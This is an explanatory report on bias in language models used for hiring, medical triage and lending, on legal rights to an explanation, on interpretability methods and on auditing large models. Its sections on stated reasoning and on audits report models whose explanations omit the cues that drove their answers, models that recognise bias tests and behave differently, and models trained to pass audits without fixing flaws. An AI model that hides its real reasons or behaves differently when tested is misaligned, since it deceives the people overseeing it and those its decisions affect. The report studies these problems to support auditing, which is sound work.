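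More recent models show less bias still, at least when the name is the only clue to an applicant's race. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on hiring, lending and medical triage. They planned 36 comparisons between white and other applicants. About two of these would look like bias by chance under the usual standard of significance, so they applied a stricter one, which none of the 36 met. In hiring, the gap in yes-or-no decisions between Black and white applicants was 0.2 percentage points, too small to distinguish from zero. Black applicants scored 0.047 points higher on a five-point scale, a difference that also fell short of the stricter standard.

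Vohra and Ravikiran found that the order in which candidates were listed had at least as large an effect. When models ranked four candidates, the first on the list gained 0.11 places simply by being first. In one check, new wording seemed to turn Black applicants' small advantage into a disadvantage of 0.32 points. The researchers then noticed that the two groups had been given different CVs, and when they compared like with like, the effect almost disappeared.

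### Why the hiring results disagree

The models' task matters a great deal. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, asked five models to estimate salaries rather than choose whom to interview. They made 12 versions of each of 2,484 CVs, one for a man and one for a woman from each of six ethnic groups, and kept the work history, education and skills the same. Every model gave the men's versions higher estimates on average, by 1% to 2.8%.

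GPT-4o-mini's results in the two experiments seem to contradict each other. It was more likely to choose women for interviews in the experiment by Gao and colleagues, but it estimated men's salaries $899 higher in the one by Keita and colleagues. Much of the difference comes from how the CVs described the candidates. To make the CVs realistic, Keita and colleagues had also described the men with words like "decisive" and the women with words like "empathetic". They then ran a smaller experiment on 300 CVs to separate the effect of these descriptions from that of the name, title and pronouns. The descriptions raised GPT-4o-mini's salary estimates for men, while a man's name made no clear difference.

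The DeepSeek, Llama and Mistral models, however, offered between 1.2% and 1.5% more to the same person under a man's name when told to act as an ordinary recruiter. When told to act as a senior expert with training in fairness, only Llama still offered significantly more under a man's name, although every model still offered higher salaries for the masculine descriptions. A few sentences in the system prompt may therefore change the result of a fairness test, which is a reason to test the finished product as well as the model. Gao and colleagues found that models from the DeepSeek and Llama families favoured women for interviews. A product built on such a model might be more likely to select a woman for interview and then suggest a lower salary for her.

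The bias a test finds also depends on which clue to a person's identity it uses. Keita and colleagues cite research in which models suggested less prestigious jobs to people who wrote in African American English, and a 2024 experiment in which GPT-4 ranked a CV lower if it mentioned awards related to disability. An experiment that changes only names would miss both effects. It can also miss bias that depends on a combination of traits, such as race and gender. In another experiment they cite, a GPT model scored about 361,000 CVs and gave women higher scores but Black men lower ones.

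Models may also behave differently when a request looks like a test. When Vohra and Ravikiran showed models four identical CVs under names suggesting different races, the models always ranked them equal. When asked afterwards, the models usually identified the request as a check for bias. They also ranked the candidates equal when only a hobby differed, so the equal rankings don't prove a hidden preference, but they make such a test nearly useless. Realistic material can reveal a bias that a simpler test misses. Keita and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment by Karvonen and Marks in which simple instructions to avoid bias stopped working once the researchers added realistic details about the job. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points, in favour of Black and female candidates.

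There is much less evidence about age, the subject of the collective claim against Workday and possibly the reason for the bookkeeper's rejection. Gao and colleagues and Keita and colleagues kept each candidate's age the same throughout, and Vohra and Ravikiran changed only the names. Yet a review of experiments with human employers, which Keita and colleagues cite, found that discrimination against older applicants was at least as severe as ethnic discrimination. Finding no race gap in a recent model is therefore little evidence of how it would treat a 52-year-old.

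### Medicine

Doctors' decisions contain plenty of bias for models to learn. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, cite a study of emergency patients with similar pain scores in which 45% of women and 56% of men received an opioid. They also cite an experiment in which half of a sample of white medical students and trainee doctors held false beliefs about biological differences between Black and white people. Participants with these beliefs rated a Black patient's pain as less severe.

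In a 2025 study in *Nature Medicine*, Mahmud Omar and colleagues gave nine language models 1,000 emergency cases, repeating each with 32 different patient backgrounds but the same clinical details. They collected more than 1.7 million recommendations. According to *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025), an account from Mount Sinai, the researchers' hospital group, the models recommended scans such as CT or MRI more often for high-income patients and more often advised no further tests for low-income patients.

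The review *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that the models more often recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments for patients described as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. They recommended mental health assessments six or seven times as often when patients were described as LGBTQIA+. More care is not necessarily better, because unnecessary procedures carry risks and an unnecessary psychiatric referral can insult a patient who came in for a physical injury.

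Young and Matthews reached a more reassuring result in November 2026. They tested 17 models in 24 configurations, including GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on cases of patients in pain. The patients came from four racial groups and both sexes, and the researchers either stated each patient's race and sex or suggested them with a name. None of the 1,386 comparisons was significant after correction for the number of tests. On 50 cases written by clinicians, nearly every difference in estimated pain was less than a quarter of a point on a 0-to-10 scale.

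The evidence on opioids was weaker. In the first part of the study, which used four models and six cases, Young and Matthews could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points in how often the models recommended opioids. That is larger than the 11-point gap between men and women in the emergency study, so a model could be as biased as the doctors were without this part of the study showing it.

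The two experiments tested different things, so they conflict less than they appear to. Omar and colleagues varied income, housing and sexuality as well as race, and asked for several kinds of decision, while Young and Matthews varied only race and sex and asked about pain. Young and Matthews also describe an audit of emergency triage in which homelessness, psychiatric history and substance use led to harmful changes in priority, but race and language did not. Social circumstances may now influence the models more than race does, although the effects that Omar and colleagues found for Black patients don't fully fit this explanation.

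Bias also varies between tasks and models. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* examined three Chinese models, Baichuan, Qwen and Ernie. Baichuan was more likely than the others to leave ethnic minorities out of the cases it wrote for teaching medical students. Qwen suggested that women needed less pain medication.

Some apparent bias is randomness. Researchers often measure bias by counting how many answers change when they change a patient's sex, but answers can also change when the same prompt is repeated. In one experiment that Young and Matthews cite, a clinical AI agent chose a different action in 8.7% of repeated runs, and in 17.9% when the question concerned controlled substances. In an earlier audit of emergency triage, Young and Matthews found that changing the patient's sex changed between 9.9% and 43.8% of answers, depending on the model. The lowest rate could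 be mostly noise, but the highest is harder to explain that way.

The choice of model mattered far more than the patient's identity. The same white male patient received the higher opioid dose in 6% to 93% of answers, depending on the configuration. The software and prompt format also varied, so the models may not account for all of this difference. Still, a hospital could choose a model that undertreats every group equally, and comparisons between groups would not reveal the undertreatment.

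### Lending

There is less evidence on lending. Vohra and Ravikiran gave their five models 12 credit files under names suggesting different races and sexes. The models approved 56% of the applications overall, and no group's approval rate differed significantly from that of white applicants. When the models ranked applicants against one another, the experiment could not reliably detect a disadvantage smaller than 0.132 places. In the earlier research on charitable aid that prompted the experiment, the largest disadvantage for any group was 0.067 places, so the experiment could have missed a similar one in lending.

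Changing only the name on a credit file also misses the most likely ways for lending to disadvantage a group, because the experiment holds income, postcode and credit history constant, and all of these can differ between groups. Gao and colleagues cite research on older machine learning models in credit markets, which found that better predictions of who would repay could also widen the gap between racial groups. A bank that used a language model to assess loans would have to look for this effect in its own records of approvals and repayments, which outside researchers can't normally see.

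## Can anyone explain why a model gave a particular answer?

In both the European Union and the United States, a bank that uses a language model to refuse a loan must usually give the applicant some explanation of the decision. The laws require different things, and none of them specifies how to derive an explanation from a model with billions of parameters.

### What the law asks for

Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, people can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved" when software alone makes a decision that has legal or similarly serious effects on them. *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, a briefing by the law firm Arthur Cox, describes a 2023 ruling that a credit score itself counts as such a decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract.

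In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled on what a company must tell someone it has assessed automatically. An Austrian phone operator had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated her a poor risk. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", and sent her a score that suggested her credit was very good. The CJEU held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that she has a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complex formula or a description of every step is not enough, because neither is concise or easy to understand. The company must make clear which of her data it used, however complicated the calculation. The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would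 have changed the result.

Dun & Bradstreet had also argued that its method was a trade secret. The CJEU ruled that a company making this argument must show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see.

The AI Act gives the affected person a separate right to demand "clear and meaningful explanations" from the deployer about the AI system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements, according to the European Commission's *Article 86* page. The right covers nearly all the listed high-risk systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness, as Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) notes. Unlike the GDPR right, it applies even when the software doesn't decide alone. Kowalski's *AI Act* (2026) reports that under the Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement doesn't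 affect whether a system is high-risk.

People disagree about how much this adds. An article from AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms and society, argues that the new right may have limited effect because the GDPR overshadows it. BEUC, the federation of European consumer groups that called for Article 86, insists in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. It is also unclear whether anyone can use the right yet. The Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, according to FPF's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. The 2026 amendments in *AI Act Documents* postponed the rules for classifying these systems as high-risk to 2 December 2027, but did not postpone Article 86.

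American lenders must give an applicant the principal reasons for refusing her credit. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, gives the official interpretation of this duty in its *Comment for 1002.9*. The reasons must accurately describe the factors "actually considered or scored", and listing more than four is unlikely to help her. A lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against her, so "length of residence" is enough. But it must name every principal reason, even one with no obvious link to repayment, such as the age of her car.

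The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) applied the duty to give reasons for refusing credit to AI. Under the circular, lenders could not use an algorithm too complex for them to give specific and accurate reasons, and not understanding their own methods was no defence. The CFPB withdrew the circular in May 2025, but the duty remains. A federal rule of April 2026 narrowed fair lending law, but none of the three main changes described in Steptoe's *CFPB finalizes rule narrowing fair lending regulations* concerns refusal notices. Colorado and California have their own notice rules.

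### Explaining a decision and explaining a model

A refused applicant needs to know what she can correct, dispute or change. An engineer or inspector needs an account of the model good enough to predict how it will treat other people. The Austrian case involved both needs. An expert appointed by the Vienna court wanted the customer to receive the formula, her value for each factor and a year of scores calculated by the same rule, so that she could check what the company told her. The CJEU considered a formula a poor explanation for a customer, though an expert could use it to recalculate the customer's score.

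With a language model, even an expert who has all the parameters can reproduce an answer without learning why the model gave it.

Suppose a woman applies for a loan at a bank that uses a language model to assess applications. The model reads her application and bank statements and gives "approve" a probability of 0.20. The bank refuses everyone below 0.50, so it refuses her. Her file mentions a missed card payment and a job she started four months ago.

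### Scoring the influence of each input

Input attribution assigns each part of the input a score for its influence on the answer. The two best-known methods, LIME and SHAP, need only the model's inputs and outputs. Both change the input and observe what happens. Suppose the bank runs four versions of the borrower's file:

| Version of the file | Probability of "approve" |
|---|---|
| No missed payment, long-standing job | 0.90 |
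| Missed payment, long-standing job | 0.70 |
| No missed payment, new job | 0.80 |
| Missed payment, new job (the real file) | 0.20 |

SHAP adds the factors one at a time, measures how much each one changes the result, and averages those changes over every possible order. The missed payment lowers the probability by 0.20 if it is added first and by 0.60 if it is added after the new job, so its score is the average, −0.40. The new job lowers the probability by 0.10 if it is added first and by 0.50 if it is added second, so its score is −0.30. The two scores add up to −0.70, which is the whole fall from 0.90 to 0.20.

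LIME makes many altered copies of the file, gives more weight to those most like the original, and fits a formula in which each factor adds or subtracts a fixed amount. If it gave these four versions equal weight, the formula would start at 1.00 and subtract 0.40 for the missed payment and 0.30 for the new job. This predicts 0.30 for the borrower, but the model's answer was 0.20. The formula can't capture that the two facts together lower the answer by more than the sum of their separate effects.

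The scores also don't show that fixing either problem would have got her the loan. They depend on whom she is compared with. If she is compared with people who have also just changed jobs, her missed payment accounts for the entire fall from 0.80 to 0.20, and her job has a score of zero. Both calculations are correct, so a bank can change the list of reasons by choosing the comparison group.

A model's answer is harder to explain when the input is long. Twenty factors have more than a million combinations, so the software can only sample the possible combinations of words in a file of several thousand words. Deleting words can also change the meaning of a sentence. If LIME removes "never" from "has never missed a payment", it tests the model on a borrower who has missed one. The CFPB warned in its 2022 circular that such methods only approximate a model, and that lenders must be able to check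 the approximation, which may be impossible for the least interpretable models.

Researchers check attribution methods by deleting the sentences that a method ranks as most influential and measuring how the model's output changes. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) applies this test to a method designed for models that generate text step by step. The paper reports that on two small models, the new method beat a simpler one in all 40 comparisons, with an average improvement of 11%. This result does not show that either method is accurate enough for a letter to a borrower.

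### Asking the model for its reasons

Many models write out their reasoning before or along with an answer. This stated reasoning, also called chain of thought, can look like a loan officer's notes. It is faithful if it mentions the things that determined the answer.

Researchers usually test faithfulness by planting a cue in a question. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes a 2023 study in which Miles Turpin and colleagues used cues such as a pattern in the answers to example questions, or a suggested answer attributed to an authority. The cues influenced the models' answers, but the stated reasoning didn't mention them.

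In 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave six kinds of hint to models trained specifically to reason at length. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's 39%. Reasoning that omitted the hint was longer on average than reasoning that mentioned it, so a detailed explanation is not necessarily reliable. When training rewarded models for exploiting hints, their reasoning mentioned that they had done so less than 2% of the time.

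Young extended the experiment to 12 models with publicly available parameters, using 498 multiple-choice questions and 41,832 runs. The models acknowledged an influential hint at rates ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training predicted its rate better than its size did. The measurement is rough, because three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. This difference is too small to explain the gap between the highest and lowest rates, but large enough to make ranking models with similar rates meaningless.

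A keyword search in the same study found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the models' preliminary reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers. Applicants normally see only the final answer. Even the preliminary reasoning may be written after the model has reached its answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers examined models' internal activity and found that the models settled on an answer early but kept generating reasoning.

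Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, tested what eleven leading models disclose to the user. They gave each model a factual question with a user's suggested answer, and told it to finish by naming any information it had relied on. Then they removed the suggestion and asked the question four more times. When a model had originally given the suggested answer, they counted the suggestion as influential if the model repeated that answer at most once in the four repeats, and as having no influence if it did so at least three times.

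Nine of the eleven models acknowledged influential suggestions in only 1% to 31% of cases. GPT-5 mini did so in 71%, but it also credited the user in 65% of the cases where the suggestion had made no difference. GPT-5.5 acknowledged influential suggestions in 55% of cases and wrongly credited the user in 23%. Zhou and colleagues average a model's success rates on cases where the suggestion mattered and cases where it didn't, so GPT-5.5 scores (0.55 + 0.77)/2 = 0.66. No model scored higher, and guessing would score 0.50.

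Training can help. Zhou and colleagues took small models' own answers, corrected only the closing statement about what the model had relied on, and trained the models on the result. For one model, Qwen3-8B, the score rose from 0.49 to 0.86. Training it instead to acknowledge the suggestion in its preliminary reasoning did not help the user, because its final statements stayed at 0.50. The better method still left errors in about one answer in six and barely improved the disclosure of notes in the system prompt, where a bank would probably put its lending instructions. The questions were trivia with short answers, so the method might do worse on a loan file, where dozens of facts could affect the answer.

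Suppose a branch employee had typed "I would decline this one" into the borrower's file. The model might refuse her because of that note and then write a fluent explanation citing her missed payment. The bank could check whether the note mattered by running the file several times without it, which is more reliable than asking the model. Zhou and colleagues recommend such reruns for high-stakes uses.

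Stated reasoning still has some value to an inspector. Young cites an argument by Bowen Baker and colleagues that it can help people monitor models even when it doesn't fully match the internal computation. An inspector who searched 10,000 refusals and found reasoning that mentioned applicants' nationality would have serious grounds to challenge the bank, but she would learn very little if she found no such reasoning.

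### Tracing the computation

Circuit tracing tries to follow the computation inside the model. Researchers first build a replacement model, an approximation that breaks the original's internal activity into a large number of features. Only a few features are active at a time, and ideally each one corresponds to a recognisable idea, such as late payment. For a given prompt, software then draws a graph that connects the input words to the active features and the features to the possible outputs. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026), which uses these graphs to look for stated reasoning that doesn't match the computation, gives the formula for the strength of each connection:

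A = a × w

Here, a is how active the feature is, and w is its influence on the next feature or output. If a late-payment feature had an activity of 2.0 and an influence of 0.3 on "decline", it would add 2.0 × 0.3 = 0.6 to that word's score.

The graph describes the replacement, which can differ from the real model. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) explains that the replacement also freezes attention, the mechanism that determines which earlier words a language model draws on. A graph could therefore show that the late payment counted against the borrower without showing why the model drew on that line rather than on her ten years of punctual rent.

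Somebody also has to work out what the features mean. *ADAG* (2026) presents software that discards the weaker connections, groups the remaining parts and describes each group in words. This saves labour, but the explanation is only as good as the automatic descriptions. Researchers can test a description by altering the feature's activity and seeing whether the answer changes. Auditors can use the same technique to look for bias.

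Anthropic's researchers introduced these graphs in 2025 and reported that the graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, most of which were far shorter than a loan file. Scientists can still learn a great deal about models at that success rate, but a bank can't rely on the method to explain every refusal to an applicant. Many banks couldn't use it anyway, because they reach the model over the internet and have no access to its parameters.

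### What the borrower would learn

The table applies each method to the invented borrower. Its legal verdicts are estimates because the laws set standards for the explanation but don't specify a method.

| Method | What she might hear | GDPR | Article 86 | US refusal notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input attribution | "Your missed payment counted most, then your new job" | Possibly, if the bank has checked the scores | Covers the main elements, but not the system's role | Yes, if the scores are accurate |
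| Stated reasoning | "A recent missed payment suggests a higher risk" | Not without evidence that this was the real basis | Not without the same evidence | Not without the same evidence |
| Circuit tracing | "A late-payment feature added 0.6 to the score for 'decline'" | No, too hard to understand | No, for the same reason | Only if an expert can translate it into a factor |
| Rerunning the file with changes | "With no missed payment, or with longer in your job, you would have got the loan" | Probably | Covers the main elements, but not the system's role | Yes, if the bank tested the facts that mattered |

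The bank can explain the system's role without looking inside the model. For example, it could tell her that the model recommended refusal and an employee confirmed it without reading the file. That might be the most useful sentence in the letter, because it gives her grounds to ask for a proper review.

Rerunning the file comes closest to the kind of explanation that the CJEU suggested, and it is the only method in the table that shows her what would have made a difference. But the bank has to repeat each run because the answers vary by chance, and it will discover the effect of the employee's note only if it thinks to remove the note. It also has to choose realistic changes. Telling her that she would have got the loan if she were 20 years older doesn't help her get one, though it might help her lawyer argue age discrimination.

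The American notice requires less information but depends more on the lender knowing the real reasons for the decision. "Missed payment" and "length of employment" would look adequate on the form even if the real reason was the note. One method the CFPB accepts for choosing reasons is to find the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below people who only just passed. A lender with a scorecard can do this in minutes, but one with a language model would have to estimate each factor's points with a method like SHAP.

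### Interpretable models or tested behaviour?

Some people conclude that regulators should ban opaque models from making such decisions. Tripathi (2024), in *The AI "black box" conundrum*, argues that regulation can't be effective if nobody understands the thing it regulates, and that a borrower who can't learn why a bank refused her can't fix the problem. He favours "glass box" systems, whose algorithm, training data and model are all open to inspection. He also argues that this doesn't require giving up accuracy, citing several cases in which interpretable models did as well as opaque ones, including the 2018 Explainable Machine Learning Challenge. That competition used a table of credit data, so it is good evidence that a bank with such a table doesn't need a language model, but weak evidence about tasks that require reading thousands of words of free text.

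The alternative to explaining a model's answers is to judge the model by how it behaves in tests. Doctors prescribe some drugs whose mechanism nobody fully understands, because trials have shown that they work. Human loan officers can't always explain their own decisions accurately either. Explanations can also create false confidence. A bank could give every refused applicant a plausible reason and still reject one group unfairly. Comparing outcomes across groups might reveal the unfairness when the individual reasons would not. A transparent rule can also be unfair, such as a scorecard that openly deducts points for a poor postcode.

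But a test result is an average over many cases. A model that is right 98% of the time is still wrong about one borrower in 50, and if the bank mixed up her file with someone else's, the average won't help her find out. Testers would also miss a problem like the employee's note if none of their test files contained such a note. Tests are therefore better for deciding whether a bank may use a model at all, while explanations are better for finding mistakes in individual cases.

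The withdrawn American circular took a position between the two. It let lenders use any type of model as long as they could give accurate reasons for its decisions. For credit, it seems right to put this burden on lenders, because they choose the model. But if lenders can't validate their attribution scores, the rule comes close to banning the use of language models to make the final decision.

A lender could still use a language model for part of the work. Young describes a method by Lyu and colleagues in which a model translates a question into code, and running the code produces the answer. The reasoning is then faithful by design, although the method works only for problems that people can express as code. Similarly, a bank could have a language model read the borrower's statements and record "one missed payment, four months in job", and let a scorecard make the decision. The bank would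 lose whatever else the model might have picked up from the text. If the model misread a statement, nobody could explain why, but the borrower could see what it had recorded and prove it wrong.

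## How is a model with billions of parameters audited?

Suppose an outside auditor is checking the fictional CV-screening product that rejected the 52-year-old bookkeeper. She has to choose a claim to test and a standard to test it against, get access to the product, write test cases, run enough of them to rule out chance, and report her findings. She can't do this by reading the model's parameters, but most of the work would be the same for a model a thousandth of the size.

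### The claim and the standard

An auditor could test a claim such as "for office jobs, the product selects applicants over 50 as often as younger applicants with the same qualifications", but nobody can test one as broad as "the product is fair".

Other claims concern the model itself or the company that trained it. *Auditing large language models* (Mökander et al., 2023) proposed a separate audit for each layer.

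| Layer | What the auditor examines | Access needed | What the audit can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | The provider's procedures, records and division of responsibility | Documents, staff, premises and training data | Whether the provider has a working system for finding and handling risks | How the model treats a particular applicant |
| Model | Performance, robustness, information security and truthfulness, before anyone adapts the model | Parameters and training data | General weaknesses, and some sources of bias in the data | Whether a product built on the model discriminates |
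| Application | A product's purpose and its effects, before and after release | Often only inputs and outputs | Whether this product rejects one group more often | Why it does so, and how other products behave |

Each audit is supposed to inform the others. The software firm learns from the model audit what the model is bad at, and the provider learns from application audit records what to fix. Mökander and colleagues leave discrimination mainly to the application audit, because what counts as unjust depends on the context and the country. Yet they would make the governance and model audits compulsory for every provider and use application audits more selectively. Those priorities look doubtful for hiring, because the application audit is most likely to catch the bookkeeper's problem.

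The standard has to specify how large a difference is acceptable and who has the burden of proof. Suppose a regulator tolerates a gap of up to 5 percentage points in interview rates. The auditor tests 1,000 older and 1,000 younger applicants, about half of whom get interviews, and finds a gap of 2 points. The margin of error is about 4.4 points, so the true gap could plausibly be between −2.4 and 6.4 points. On this evidence, the product passes if the law presumes it is fair until someone proves otherwise, but fails if the firm has to prove that the gap is at most 5 points.

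*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) compares the starting assumption of a statistical test to a legal presumption, which puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to overturn it. The paper points out that New York City's rules for audits of hiring tools call for enough data to be "statistically significant" without explaining what that means, so the auditor has to decide.

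### How much access does an auditor need?

Outside auditors of commercial models have mostly had black-box access, which lets them only send inputs and read outputs. White-box access lets them examine and alter the model's parameters and internal activity. Grey-box access lies between the two and might include the probability that the model gives each answer. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) adds "outside-the-box" access, which covers material such as documents, code, training data and the provider's own test results.

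Casper and colleagues argue mainly that a finite number of queries can't guarantee anything about a black box without further assumptions. A test can reveal a failure, but a model that passes may still fail on other inputs. An auditor with black-box access also can't test the model separately from the filters around it, so she can't tell whether the model or a filter prevented a bad answer. A developer who knows the test can train the model to pass it without fixing the underlying flaw.

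White-box access allows different kinds of test. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model adjusts its answers to suit a user's politics. Without white-box access, she can only collect examples of its answers, but with it she can train a simple program to guess the user's politics from the model's internal activity. If the program can't, that is stronger evidence that the model won't pander in this way. She can also train the model a little further to check for harmful abilities that earlier training only suppressed, since a small number of new examples can bring them back. White-box methods also help in testing closed models. Researchers used open models to develop several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2.

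Cen and Alur, by contrast, consider black-box access the necessary minimum and think auditors often don't need full access. Black-box tests are run on the actual product, still work after the provider redesigns the model, and require the provider to reveal little about how the model works. Training data and records of the training procedure are weaker evidence on their own, because the same data or procedure can produce models that behave quite differently.

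Documents can reveal choices that tests miss. Cen and Alur describe how, around 2017, a formula Facebook used to rank posts counted an emotional reaction as five "likes". Facebook's data scientists found that posts that drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, but the public learned of this only in 2021, from a whistleblower. An auditor who had seen the formula could have asked Facebook to justify it years earlier.

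The two papers disagree less than they seem to, since Cen and Alur accept that black-box tests can't reveal a developer's intentions. An auditor with black-box access can find out whether the CV-screening product selects older applicants less often, if she runs enough cases. She needs more than black-box access to find out why, or to look for a rare failure.

### Secrets and supervised access

Providers worry that deeper access could leak their trade secrets, and a leaked model could also reach people who would misuse it. While lobbying on the draft AI Act in 2021, Google argued that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to its source code. Casper and colleagues call that claim unsubstantiated, but they take the risk of leaks seriously and suggest several ways to reduce it.

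An auditor could send her analysis to the provider's servers, which would run it on the model and return the results without letting her copy the parameters. She could develop the analysis beforehand on a mock version of the model. If she needs unrestricted access, she could work in a secure room at the provider's premises, much as International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors visit nuclear facilities. Confidentiality agreements and conflict-of-interest rules, like those for financial auditors, would cover what she learns. Remote access is hard to secure because some internal measurements would allow her to reconstruct the parameters. Casper and colleagues therefore want a procedure for settling disputes over particular requests.

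Practice is well behind these proposals. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (2025) describes on-site evaluation as the preferred format, but one that is currently unfeasible. According to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), outside evaluators often still have only black-box access, sometimes along with the model's stated reasoning, and get days rather than weeks. The paper proposes three levels of access, from black-box with minimal information to white-box with comprehensive information. It concerns tests for dangerous capabilities, but an auditor looking for bias would face the same limits.

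### The range of inputs

A black-box test works the same way whether a model has a million parameters or a trillion, but size makes some parts of an audit harder. Larger models usually cost more to query, an auditor with white-box access needs computers that can hold all the parameters, and tracing a decision through those parameters is far harder than reading a scorecard.

The bigger obstacle is the number of possible inputs. A scorecard with 20 yes-or-no questions has about a million possible sets of answers, so a computer could test them all. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens can receive about 10^470 different texts of 100 tokens, and most CVs are longer than that. The auditor can test only a tiny sample, and her result depends on how she chooses it.

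Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, showed that an audit's result can depend on the details in the prompt. They had models screen 111 real CVs from the information technology sector, changed the names to suggest a different race or sex, and tried four instructions not to discriminate. With simple prompts, the instructions worked, and the racial gaps in interview rates were about 2 percentage points at most in the open models. They then added Meta's name, location and workplace culture, taken from its careers page. The gap for one open model, Mistral Small 24B, rose from 2 to 11 points in favour of Black candidates.

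GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only "yes" or "no". The gaps disappeared when the models had to write out their reasoning first, then returned when the prompt also restricted interviews to the top 10% of candidates. Removing the phrases that praised diversity from Meta's description made little difference to the results.

The stated reasoning would not have helped an auditor. Karvonen and Marks checked it with a keyword search and a GPT-4o review and found no mention of race or sex, even for the 63 CVs on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the candidate's apparent race or sex changed.

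Newer models may behave differently, but an auditor should still test with the employer's actual system prompt, job adverts and cut-off. Even Karvonen and Marks mostly used prompts without detailed job descriptions, and they didn't test for age bias.

### How many cases are enough?

Suppose the product selects 51% of younger applicants and 49% of older ones. The auditor wants an 80% chance of detecting this gap, and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is no gap. The usual formula for the number of independent cases in each group is:

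n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here, p₁ and p₂ are the selection rates, 1.96 corresponds to the 5% false alarm rate and 0.84 to the 80% chance of detection. The result is about 9,800 applicants per group. The formula doesn't include the number of parameters, but it does include the square of the gap between p₁ and p₂, so detecting a gap half as large takes four times as many cases.

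The number of cases needed grows quickly with the number of things to check. For ten groups, 20 jobs and five wordings of the prompt, the auditor needs 10 × 20 × 5 × 9,800 = 9.8 million cases. If she compares nine of the groups with the tenth for every job and wording, she makes 900 comparisons. With that many comparisons, she needs a stricter standard of significance, like the one Vohra and Ravikiran applied, which requires still more cases.

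Pairing the cases, as in a correspondence experiment, saves most of this work, because differences in qualifications no longer blur the comparison. Only the pairs that get different answers matter. If d is the share of such pairs, the number of pairs she needs is roughly:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × d / (p₁ − p₂)²

In the hiring experiment by Gao and colleagues, GPT-3.5-turbo gave different answers for about 6% of pairs. At that rate, the auditor would need about 1,200 pairs to detect a 2-point gap, which is 2,400 answers instead of 19,600. The full set of groups, jobs and wordings would take about 1.2 million answers.

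But pairing works well only if the model's answers are stable. If the software drew each answer at random, with a 50% chance of "yes" for every applicant, half the pairs would differ by chance alone, and the auditor would need 9,800 pairs. Grey-box access would solve this, because she could read the probability of "yes" directly. Pairing also misses disparate impact, as does any test that changes only names.

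An auditor needs a different calculation for rare harms. Suppose she looks for cases in which the product invents a criminal record for an applicant, and finds none in n independent trials. If the true rate is r, the chance of n clean trials is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the 95% upper limit on r, which is about 3/n. After 3,000 clean trials, she can conclude only that the rate is probably below 1 in 1,000. A product that reads a million CVs a year could still invent nearly 1,000 criminal records, and showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about 3 million clean trials. Either conclusion would apply only to CVs like the ones she tested.

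### Choosing queries more cleverly

Hartmann and colleagues tested GPT-4.1-mini on biographies and reduced the number of queries by choosing those likely to be most informative. They measured a gap in accuracy rather than in selection rates, so their figures aren't comparable with the 9,800 above.

The auditor starts with a small sample of the audited model's answers and trains two small language models to imitate them. She trains one to show the largest possible gap between the groups and the other to show the smallest, while keeping both close to the answers collected so far. The audited model's true gap should lie between these two gaps. She then queries the audited model on the texts where the imitations disagree most, retrains the imitations, and repeats this until the range is narrow enough.

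Hartmann and colleagues first tested their method on a hate speech detection model that they had deliberately made biased. The method needed 144 queries on average to bring the error down to 0.02, while ordinary sampling that kept the groups in proportion needed 5,956. For GPT-4.1-mini, their method needed 340 queries and ordinary sampling needed 1,748.

The method's advantage was smaller when Hartmann and colleagues accepted an error of 0.05. At that error, the method needed 148 queries for GPT-4.1-mini and ordinary sampling needed 212, while a simplified version of the method needed only 100. For roughly the first 100 queries on the biographies, ordinary sampling was more accurate. The range was also less reliable for GPT-4.1-mini than for the hate speech model, because the small imitations resembled it less. They warn against treating the range as a guarantee in such cases.

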